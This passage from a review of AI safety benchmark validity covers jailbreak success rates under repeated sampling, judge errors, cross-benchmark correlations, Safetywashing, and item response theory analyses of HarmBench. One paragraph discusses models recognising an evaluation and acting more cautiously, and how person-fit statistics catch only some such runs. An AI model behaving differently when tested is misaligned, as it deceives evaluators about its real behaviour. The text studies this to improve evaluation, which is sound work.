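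A many-attempt rate also depends on how success is distributed across requests. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the rest, its success rate is 20 per cent whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If it instead has a 20 per cent chance of complying with each request on each attempt, the one-attempt rate is the same, but at least one of 49 attempts will almost certainly succeed for every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they repeated part of Huang's experiment. As they made the model's answers more random, the one-attempt rate mostly stayed near 20 per cent while the 49-attempt rate rose.

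They also used the 160 prompts from Chu's team to test whether jailbreaks worked better than repeated attempts. With up to 50 attempts per prompt and no jailbreak, the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.83. Chu's team had reported 0.88 for the best jailbreak and less than 0.6 for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and many of the prompts may not have been harmful. But a new jailbreak should at least outperform the same number of attempts without a jailbreak.

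Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never complies would appear to comply with 98 per cent of requests after 392 attempts at each. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the effect smaller, but it still appeared in a comparison by Schwinn and colleagues. The method that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

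The name of a success rate does not reliably show how it was calculated. "Top-1" can mean the share of requests on which at least one of several jailbreaks worked, or the success rate of the single best jailbreak. If one jailbreak works only on the first of two requests and another works only on the second, the rate is 100 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

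### Agreement with raters and the choice of construct

People who label answers to test a judge usually follow a definition the researchers gave them. If the judge's labels match theirs, it is applying that definition in much the same way, but the definition may still be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of defining an undesirable answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". People and a simple program would agree almost perfectly about which answers qualify, but the resulting score would have nothing to do with safety.

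Agreement also does not show that the requests represent the harms that matter. People labeling the answers to Chu's political prompts could agree completely about which answers comply, even though complying with some of those prompts breaks no rule. Stewart and colleagues doubt that HarmBench's requests all measure one trait, and agreement does not show that they do.

Real definitions are more sensible than the hibiscus one, but reasonable people can still reject them. For example, raters who follow Anthropic's policy would probably agree with its judge that answers about safer drug injection should fail, while a public health worker might consider the same answers safe.

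## Testing whether related benchmarks agree and unrelated ones differ

Two refusal benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent evidence), and a refusal benchmark and a reading test should rank them less similarly (discriminant evidence). Researchers can check both expectations without knowing which benchmark is right, which is useful because the field has validated few of its benchmarks. But benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure, such as a shared answer format. In the 1950s, psychologists developed a way to detect this.

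### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method for measuring it. Scores on a questionnaire about honesty depend partly on how honest people are and partly on how they tend to fill in questionnaires. To separate these influences, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and calculates the correlation between every pair of measures. The grid of these correlations is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises as the other falls.

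The invented figures below are for two constructs, refusal and freedom from bias. Each has one multiple-choice test and one test with free answers.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Good pattern | Bad pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (multiple choice), refusal (free answers) | Construct | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Bias (multiple choice), bias (free answers) | Construct | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Refusal (multiple choice), bias (multiple choice) | Format | 0.30 | 0.75 |
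| Refusal (free answers), bias (free answers) | Format | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Refusal (multiple choice), bias (free answers) | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Refusal (free answers), bias (multiple choice) | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Tests of the same construct should agree even when their formats differ, and they should agree more than tests that share only a format or nothing at all. It is a bad sign if a model's score on the multiple-choice refusal test predicts its score on the multiple-choice bias test far better than it predicts refusals in free answers. For matrices with three or more constructs, Campbell and Fiske also require the constructs to be related to one another in much the same way whichever method the researcher uses.

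A single correlation from such a matrix can mislead. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses had a correlation of 0.64 when both were measured by interview, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But attitude to the boss measured by interview had a correlation of −0.10 with the same attitude measured by checklist, so the interview scores probably reflected something about the interview method.

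A test can also fail validation by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. An early test of "social intelligence" and a test of general mental alertness both had subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with mental-alertness subtests of a different type. The data therefore provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. In most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found, the method influenced scores more than the trait did.

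### Comparing 56 benchmarks

AI safety benchmarks were not designed to fill such a grid, and few come with a validated test to compare them against, so Desai and colleagues adapted the method to groups of benchmarks. They used 17 capability benchmarks covering four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks covering seven: refusal, over-refusal (declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

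They assigned a concept to each benchmark using short phrases from the paper that introduced it. If HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, had already classified a benchmark, they used HELM's category, and they grouped the rest by similarity. For example, one paper described its dataset as a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another called its own a "content safety dataset", so they put both under safety detection.

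Some of these labels are debatable, and a different grouping could change the averages. HarmBench is labeled as a refusal benchmark, although it was introduced as a framework for automated red teaming. TruthfulQA is labeled as a knowledge benchmark, following HELM, so it counts here as a test of capability even though developers have often reported it as a safety result.

Desai and colleagues ran all 56 benchmarks on 53 models and then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four of these, the best model beat the median model by less than 5 per cent of the scale. On the other four, their ranking of three models contradicted HELM's, apparently because scores depended on following the required answer format. The instructions for one of these four, bAbI, specified a one-word answer, but the correct answers to 52 of the 1,000 questions had two words, such as "west north",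 and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair, which compares only the order in which two benchmarks rank the models. This let them compare a refusal rate with a bias score even though the scales differ. They averaged the correlations separately for pairs that shared a concept and pairs that did not. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole model families, because models from one family tend to behave alike.

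### Weak agreement on safety

Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept ranked the models fairly consistently. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Choosing a different refusal benchmark could therefore easily change how the models rank. An item response theory analysis of individual answers led to a similar conclusion.

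Except for summarization, benchmarks for different capabilities agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks for the same capability, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores hardly measured separate things. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. That difference averaged only 0.04, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

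Scores for refusal and over-refusal were related more as the benchmarks' designers would expect. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. This is a reason for developers to report both scores, but it does not show that the two benchmarks measure separate traits, because a single tendency towards caution could raise one score and lower the other.

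Format made a large difference to the bias results. Scores for different groups from the same benchmark, such as BBQ's gender and race scores, agreed much more closely than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, such as the gender scores from BBQ and DecodingTrust. The average difference in correlation was 0.72. If gender bias is a coherent property, the two gender scores should agree. A general prejudice against many groups would explain why BBQ's own scores agree, but it should also have made the two benchmarks agree.

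Desai and colleagues also used a regression to predict how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate, based on whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a model judge. Both predictors mattered, but format had a larger coefficient (0.275) than concept (0.138). When they distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

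These coefficients probably overstate the effect of format. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a model judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so two benchmarks that shared a format in the simpler comparison were nearly always both refusal tests or both capability tests. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from a collection called SG-Bench, is more informative. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the judge-scored refusal tests. This matches the bad pattern in the invented table, though it is only one benchmark.

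Capability tests can show the same problem within a single subject. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) found that the top models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when they had to complete a passage instead.

### Testing a benchmark's label

The same correlations can help check whether an individual benchmark has the right label. Desai and colleagues' relabelling test takes the benchmark's average correlation with a rival concept and subtracts its average correlation with the other benchmarks under its current label. It ignores minus signs, because a strong negative correlation also shows that two scores are related. For example, averages of 0.45 for the rival and 0.30 for the current label would give 0.15 in favour of relabelling.

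With reasoning as the rival to bias, the result for BBQ accuracy was 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). An example from Desai and colleagues suggests why. Maria and John are regular gym partners, and the question is which of them is strong. The options are "John", "Maria" and "Not answerable".

The correct answer is "Not answerable", because going to the gym together doesn't show that either person is strong. Accuracy counts two kinds of error equally here. A model that stereotypes men as strong might choose John, but a model without that stereotype might also choose him because it fails to detect that the passage doesn't answer the question.

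Suppose two models each get ten out of 100 such questions wrong. The first chooses the stereotyped person all ten times, while the second chooses that person five times and the other person five times. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but only the first model's errors suggest bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy.

Desai and colleagues also tested DecodingTrust's fairness benchmark, which asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender. A model scores worse the more its predictions differ between groups. The rival label was knowledge, and the result was 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24). The fairness benchmark correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks. They suggest that a model that knows more about real income inequalities may reproduce them in its predictions, and so get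 a worse fairness score.

This doesn't prove that the benchmark fails to measure fairness. A lender might reasonably want to know whether a model uses race to guess people's incomes, even if the guesses reflect national statistics in its training data. Desai and colleagues also chose this benchmark after seeing that it correlated strongly with knowledge in the same data, which made the test more likely to favour relabelling than if they had chosen the benchmark beforehand. The result for BBQ is more convincing because the suspicion about it came from an earlier study by other researchers.

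Both results also depend on how poorly the bias benchmarks agree with one another. A benchmark's average correlation with such a mixed group will tend to be low, so its average correlation with a more consistent group can easily be higher. In this test, BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores, but that doesn't establish which of the bias benchmarks, if any, measures bias well.

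Desai and colleagues found support for OR-Bench's label as a test of over-refusal. Their comparisons with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension gave results from −0.62 to −0.52, strongly favouring over-refusal. However, the two other over-refusal benchmarks in the main analyses used the same format and judge model as OR-Bench. Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between very similar methods as reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones. OR-Bench's result falls somewhere between the two. Comparing it with an over-refusal test scored by people, or one based on users' complaints about needless refusals, would test its label more rigorously.

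Most of these findings held regardless of the models' age or the default judge. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and those released later, and eight of nine main results held in both halves. The exception was OR-Bench, where the estimates still favoured its label but were too uncertain with half as many models. On the four benchmarks where they could replace the default judge with another model, doing so changed no result by more than 0.06.

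### Safety scores that track capability

Two years earlier, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences among models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They used each model's value on it as a capability score, then correlated the capability scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

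The table gives some of their results. They adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (single best answer) | Truthfulness | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with an answer in the text | Bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
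| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

 

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.675. By that standard, several safety benchmarks were no more distinct from capability than capability benchmarks are from each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability and training compute. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, then advertise the increase as progress on safety.

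Their two BBQ results help interpret the later relabelling test. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds of question, so the questions whose answer is in the text may account for much of the link with reasoning. Running the test separately on each kind would show whether they do.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways and found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.201. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated.

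Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar contrast in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Scores that averaged performance on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, the general knowledge exam, but the correlation was 0.16 when the score was just the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

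A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be valid. More capable models may be more truthful, in which case a good measure of truthfulness would track capability. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve in this way, and argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. This is advice about research priorities, and it can be sound even if the benchmark is valid.

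A low correlation with general ability is weak evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined towards dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. This is some evidence that it isn't just a capability test. But random numbers would also be unrelated to ability, so the benchmark needs other evidence that it measures dangerous inclinations.

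The 2026 study also compares the safety benchmarks with each other. Ren and colleagues could show that a refusal benchmark was distinct from capability, but not whether it agreed with other refusal benchmarks. Desai and colleagues could also examine the effects of format and test whether a benchmark fitted another label better.

### What weak agreement can mean

Two good measures can disagree by chance. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Models that were better at recognising safe behaviour seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful behaviour. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

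Noise in two measures weakens the correlation between them. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes about 0.31. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, used this correction when they ran nine tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. The average correlation among the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and noise was unlikely to explain why it was so low.

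Refusals partly explain why the tests disagreed. Some models refused to attempt manipulation, and the study scored each refusal as zero persuasion. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the average agreement by about a quarter. The scores therefore combined ability and willingness to persuade, and a developer worried about misuse would want to know both.

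The parts of a construct do not always need to correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five separate signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. A baby can do well on one sign and badly on another, and the total is still useful because each sign matters to the baby's condition. A safety score could work the same way. Refusing to help with weapons and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text may be largely unrelated, but a company might need its model to do both.

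This defence works only for benchmarks that claim to measure such a composite. Their developers can still test for agreement, because two benchmarks that combine the same parts with the same weights should rank models similarly, and so should two tests of any one part. The defence doesn't explain weak correlations if a developer first described refusal as a single tendency and called it a composite only after seeing them.

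Conversely, general ability can make unrelated benchmarks agree. Suppose BBQ accuracy and a reasoning test have a correlation of 0.45, and each has a correlation of 0.65 with general ability. After a standard adjustment for general ability, the correlation between them falls to about 0.05. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment in their main analyses but suggest it for future work. The adjustment might weaken the case that BBQ measures reasoning in particular, but accuracy that reflects only general ability would still be a poor measure of bias.

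Adjusting for ability can also remove part of what a benchmark should measure, because a model needs some knowledge to be truthful. Campbell and Fiske faced the same difficulty with tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. A general factor accounted for an estimated 61 per cent of the consistent variation in scores, but it could have come from experience in workshops or familiarity with multiple-choice tests. They thought only more varied traits and methods could settle the question of its source.

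After Wang and colleagues removed the part of each score that they could predict from two knowledge tests, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT's prompts, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so a researcher would hope to see them agree.

The lack of a validated reference is harder to overcome. A psychologist can compare a new depression questionnaire with one supported by decades of evidence, but Desai and colleagues had to compare each safety benchmark with others that might be just as faulty. If nine refusal benchmarks used judges that counted rambling as refusal, a tenth with careful human graders would seem to be the faulty one. Using a whole group as the reference limits the effect of any one bad benchmark, but it can't correct an error that most of them share.

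For these reasons, Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction. Campbell and Fiske listed three explanations for why two measures of a trait might disagree: neither measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. To find out which applies to two refusal benchmarks, a researcher could put the same harmful requests into both formats and run them on the same models. If the model rankings still differed, the format would be the likely cause. If they agreed, the original disagreement probably came from the choice of requests, and the researcher could then read the requests in each benchmark.

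## Testing whether the items in a benchmark measure one thing

A benchmark's average is easiest to interpret if every item depends on the same property. In that case, a model that passes the hard items should nearly always pass the easy ones, and no group of items should follow a pattern of its own. Researchers can check this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use. The check needs only a record of which models passed which items, not a second, trusted benchmark.

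### How the theory describes an answer

The two-parameter version of the theory gives the probability of a safe answer as:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the language model's level of the trait, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly the chance of passing rises as θ increases. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

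Suppose a cautious model has a θ of 1 and a permissive one has a θ of −1. The easy item might be a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, and the hard item might be a request hidden in a story.

| | Cautious model (θ = 1) | Permissive model (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item (a = 1, b = −2) | σ(3) = 0.95 | σ(1) = 0.73 |
| Hard item (a = 2, b = 1) | σ(0) = 0.50 | σ(−4) = 0.02 |

The hard item separates the two models better, partly because it has higher discrimination. If its discrimination (a) were 0.5, the permissive model's chance of passing would rise from 2 to 27 per cent, while the cautious model's would stay at 50 per cent.

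Researchers estimate θ, a and b by finding the values that best fit a table of passes and failures. The formula does not specify what trait θ represents, and it could fit well even if θ partly reflected a judge's errors.

### Items that nearly every model passes

Under this formula, an item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about a model's θ. For the cautious model above, the hard item provides 1 unit and the easy item about 0.045, so one hard item provides as much information as about 22 easy ones. Saturated benchmarks consist mostly of items that every model passes, which provide almost no information about how the models differ, however serious the harm each item concerns.

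For this reason, Stewart and colleagues could not use three of the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure refusal (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest), which models pass 92 to 94 per cent of the time on average. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67 per cent, had enough variation to test for a single trait.

Item response theory can find differences between models even near the top of the scale, though they may not mean much. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks. On AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95 per cent of the time, but their estimated θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart in θ. On 1,000 prompts, those scores mean 43 unsafe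 answers and one. That difference in unsafe answers is probably real, but four mistaken verdicts by the judge would separate 0.995 from 0.999.

### One trait or several in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the HarmBench results. They hid a fifth of the answers that 81 models gave to 398 items, fitted several versions of the theory to the remaining answers, and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated the process with five different random splits. If one trait explains the answers, adding traits should not improve the predictions much.

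They measured the errors by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of what actually happened. Lower is better. Predicting a 67 per cent chance of passing for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The best one-trait version reached 0.322, and a three-trait version reached 0.258, which means roughly that the typical probability assigned to the correct outcome rose from 72 to 77 per cent. The three-trait version did better in all five splits.

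One trait, together with differences in difficulty, predicts a good deal but misses a consistent pattern. The paper also reports a one-trait version with a log-loss of 0.470, which makes the case for several traits look stronger than it is. That version uses the two-parameter formula, and it did worse than a simpler one in which all items have the same discrimination (0.330). It also fitted the training answers worse, even though it could have matched the simpler version by setting all its discriminations equal, so the fitting procedure probably failed to find good values.

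The best one-trait version gives each item a minimum pass rate that even the least cautious model would reach. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench was the only one of their eight benchmarks where such a minimum improved the fit by one common criterion. They suggest lenient judging as a plausible cause, which would be an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness.

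The three traits correspond to HarmBench's direct, scenario and copyright requests. The first two correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A small model that can't recite a novel may therefore pass a copyright item even if it has no tendency to refuse.

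Removing the copyright items made the case for several traits much weaker. A model with separate traits for direct and scenario requests still predicted better than a one-trait model in every split, but it reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The one-trait model in this comparison was also of a type that had fitted the full set badly. There is fairly strong evidence that the copyright items differ from the rest, but only slight evidence for dividing the rest further.

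The number of traits is also uncertain. A version with seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's topics, had a log-loss of 0.255, almost the same as the version with three. These results apply to HarmBench as HELM Safety scores it, with two model judges. Errors by those judges could also create patterns among the items.

### Comparing developers on single items

If an item measures only a tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass it, whoever built them. If they are not, the item shows differential item functioning. Two groups of models can have different average scores without any item showing this. In the HELM pool, closed models passed 78 per cent of HarmBench items on average and open models 51 per cent, but after Stewart and colleagues matched the models on estimated tendency to refuse, no item showed a clear difference between the two groups.

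They also sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, then compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. Because some large differences would appear by chance across 398 items, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no developer effect. They flagged an observed difference only if it exceeded the largest difference in 95 per cent of those sets.

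This procedure flagged 13 items. Matching models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests instead left only one item flagged. A second statistical method flagged 17 items at first and two after the finer matching.

Combining different behaviours can create such flags. Suppose a model from developer X passes 90 of 100 copyright items and 60 of 100 dangerous requests, while a model from developer Y passes 60 and 90. Both total 150, so an analyst who matches models on the total will find that the copyright items seem to favour X and the dangerous requests seem to favour Y. If the analyst instead compares X's model with one from Y that also passes 90 copyright items, those items no longer seem to favour X.

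Stewart and colleagues think their results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The finer estimates come from the same items they are used to test, so matching on them can hide a real difference between developers. When they matched by topic, two cybercrime items still showed a difference. A buyer choosing between the two companies' models should probably look at the scores for each kind of request rather than treat the 13 flags as evidence that the test is biased.

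### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked a similar question about whole benchmarks. For each of their eight safety benchmarks, they estimated a separate θ for up to 192 models. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the observed correlations. This step used the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

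One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the estimates, two explained 69 per cent, and three explained 77 per cent. Adding a factor always increases the variance explained, so these percentages alone do not show how many factors there are. Some statistical criteria indicated three factors and others two, and the researchers consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion.

| Factor, as the researchers named it | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
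|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. AdvBench also tests refusal, but it fell under a different factor, together with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark.

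The scoring methods may explain this grouping. All four benchmarks under the first factor use language-model judges, and both under the third use phrase matching. AdvBench and Health-ORSC scores may therefore correlate partly because some models use the matched phrases more than others. Rescoring the AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge would test this. If AdvBench then loaded on the first factor, "contextual harm" would be largely a product of the scoring.

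The negative correlations also affect any overall safety score. A model that refuses more of everything gains on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but loses on OR-Bench-Hard, so the gains and losses partly cancel in an average of the three. The average correlation among them was −0.18, and it rose to 0.78 when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. An average that uses the reversed scores measures strictness more consistently, but it would be a bad safety score because refusing harmless requests would raise it.

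### Why both results can be right

It may seem odd that HarmBench could contain several traits and still rank models almost exactly as SORRY-Bench does. This can happen if both benchmarks mix the same traits in similar proportions. Suppose that each consists half of direct requests and half of scenarios, and that four models pass them at these rates:

| Model | Direct requests | Scenarios | Score on either benchmark |
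|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 35% |

The two benchmarks agree perfectly, but neither score shows that A and B have opposite weaknesses. High agreement between benchmarks is evidence that they measure much the same mixture, but finding out what that mixture contains still requires testing the items.

The two studies also used different versions of HarmBench. The eight-benchmark study used 296 items, about the number that would remain without the 100 copyright requests, so it probably excluded those requests. In the other study, they differed most from the rest of the items, and without them the evidence that HarmBench measures several traits was weak. The two results therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

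The agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench does not extend to refusal benchmarks in general, which Desai and colleagues found often agreed only weakly.

A one-trait estimate that agrees with the raw score is not evidence of a single trait either. The estimate is close to a weighted count of passes, so it would track the raw score even if the items measured several things. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between the estimate and the raw score on all six of their benchmarks, and concluded that the theory's assumptions appeared reasonable for tests of this kind, though they acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait.

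The same caution applies to shortened tests, because a short test that reproduces the HarmBench score also reproduces whatever mixture that score represents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate some benchmarks' full scores fairly accurately from about ten well-chosen items, which cuts the cost by 97 to 99 per cent.

### Unusual answer patterns

A model's answers may also fail to reflect its ordinary behaviour, for example because it recognises the test and acts more cautiously. Researchers can check for this with person-fit statistics, which compare a model's answers with those expected from its estimated θ. A model that fails many easy items but passes much harder ones gets an unusual person-fit value, even if its total score is typical.

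Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during evaluation. The statistic flagged 90 per cent of the runs when the instruction applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, but only 35 per cent when it applied to every item, because a uniformly cautious run looks like a run from a genuinely cautious model. Comparing the estimated θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught most of the runs that the statistic missed.

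The chosen threshold would also flag 10 per cent of the genuine models. If five models in 100 were selectively cautious, an auditor could expect to flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten genuine models. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely. A model trained to avoid detection might not be flagged at all.

### Finding faulty items

The same data can help researchers find items with a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or faulty scoring. If all the items measure one trait, models that do well overall should be more likely to pass each item, so an item that strong models fail and weak models pass is suspicious. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used correlations between items to select 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks for experts to review. In the best case, 84 per cent of the selected questions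 were flawed.

One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. One flawed item, meant to test whether a model would write a negative stereotype, used slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who was a technology entrepreneur. Models that did not recognize "bird" as slang for a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better. Few reviewers would notice this flaw among more than 5,000 prompts.

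Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, most of which ask a model to choose the better of two or more answers. For each item, they used results from 114 models to test whether stronger models chose the labelled answer more often or less often than weaker ones. According to a reference check, 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. The method flagged 4 to 7 per cent of the items in the five safety sections.

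In the reference check, GPT-5.4 weighed the judgements of several strong models, so the check was not independent of the judgements that had made the items look suspicious. This matters especially for safety because, if developers had trained all the strongest models to be too cautious, a correct label that favoured a helpful answer would look wrong. Land and Bikel recommend reviewing flagged items rather than automatically relabelling them.

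Truong and colleagues acknowledge that an item can also look faulty because it measures a different trait from the others. Deleting HarmBench's copyright items would make the remaining items more consistent, but the benchmark would no longer cover copyright. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the benchmark is supposed to cover, which can't be determined from the statistics.

### Few models and shared ancestry

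Educational testers often have thousands of test-takers, while AI researchers usually have fewer models than items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 sets of conditions. They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were unevenly distributed.

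Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a similar problem in their data. They split their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items in each benchmark. With an ordinary fit, in the other half those items kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench. A method that pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent.

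Many models are also closely related. The 81 models in the HELM pool include DeepSeek R1 with its reasoning shown and with it hidden, and Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. For estimating an average, four models whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 unrelated models. Land and Bikel excluded near-duplicates from their study and still warn that they had fewer than 114 independent models.

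Several traits could also seem necessary because some of the models are related. When Stewart and colleagues hid answers, they left other answers from the same model and its relatives in view, so an analysis with more traits could predict better partly by fitting patterns shared within each family. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a harder test in one of their checks, hiding whole models, and again found that one trait was too few. Relatives of the hidden models could still remain in the data, so hiding whole families would be more convincing.

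All of these estimates, including each item's difficulty, depend on which models are in the pool. The HELM pool ranges from GPT-3.5 to models released in late 2025, such as GPT-5.1. The stronger models of late 2026 may be closer to saturating HarmBench, and the remaining differences between them may reflect different traits. Researchers can repeat the analysis only if they have results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should be required to publish these results.

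Finally, researchers have to name the factors themselves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write in a blog post that they "eyeballed" the names, and two of them fit poorly. The "truthfulness" factor includes Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, and the "contextual harm" factor includes AdvBench, whose requests are mostly direct. An experiment would test a name better than the correlations do. A researcher could train one copy of a model to refuse only copyright requests and another to refuse only dangerous ones, then check whether each copy improved only on the items that supposedly measure the kind of refusal it was trained on.

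## Testing scores against behaviour outside the benchmark

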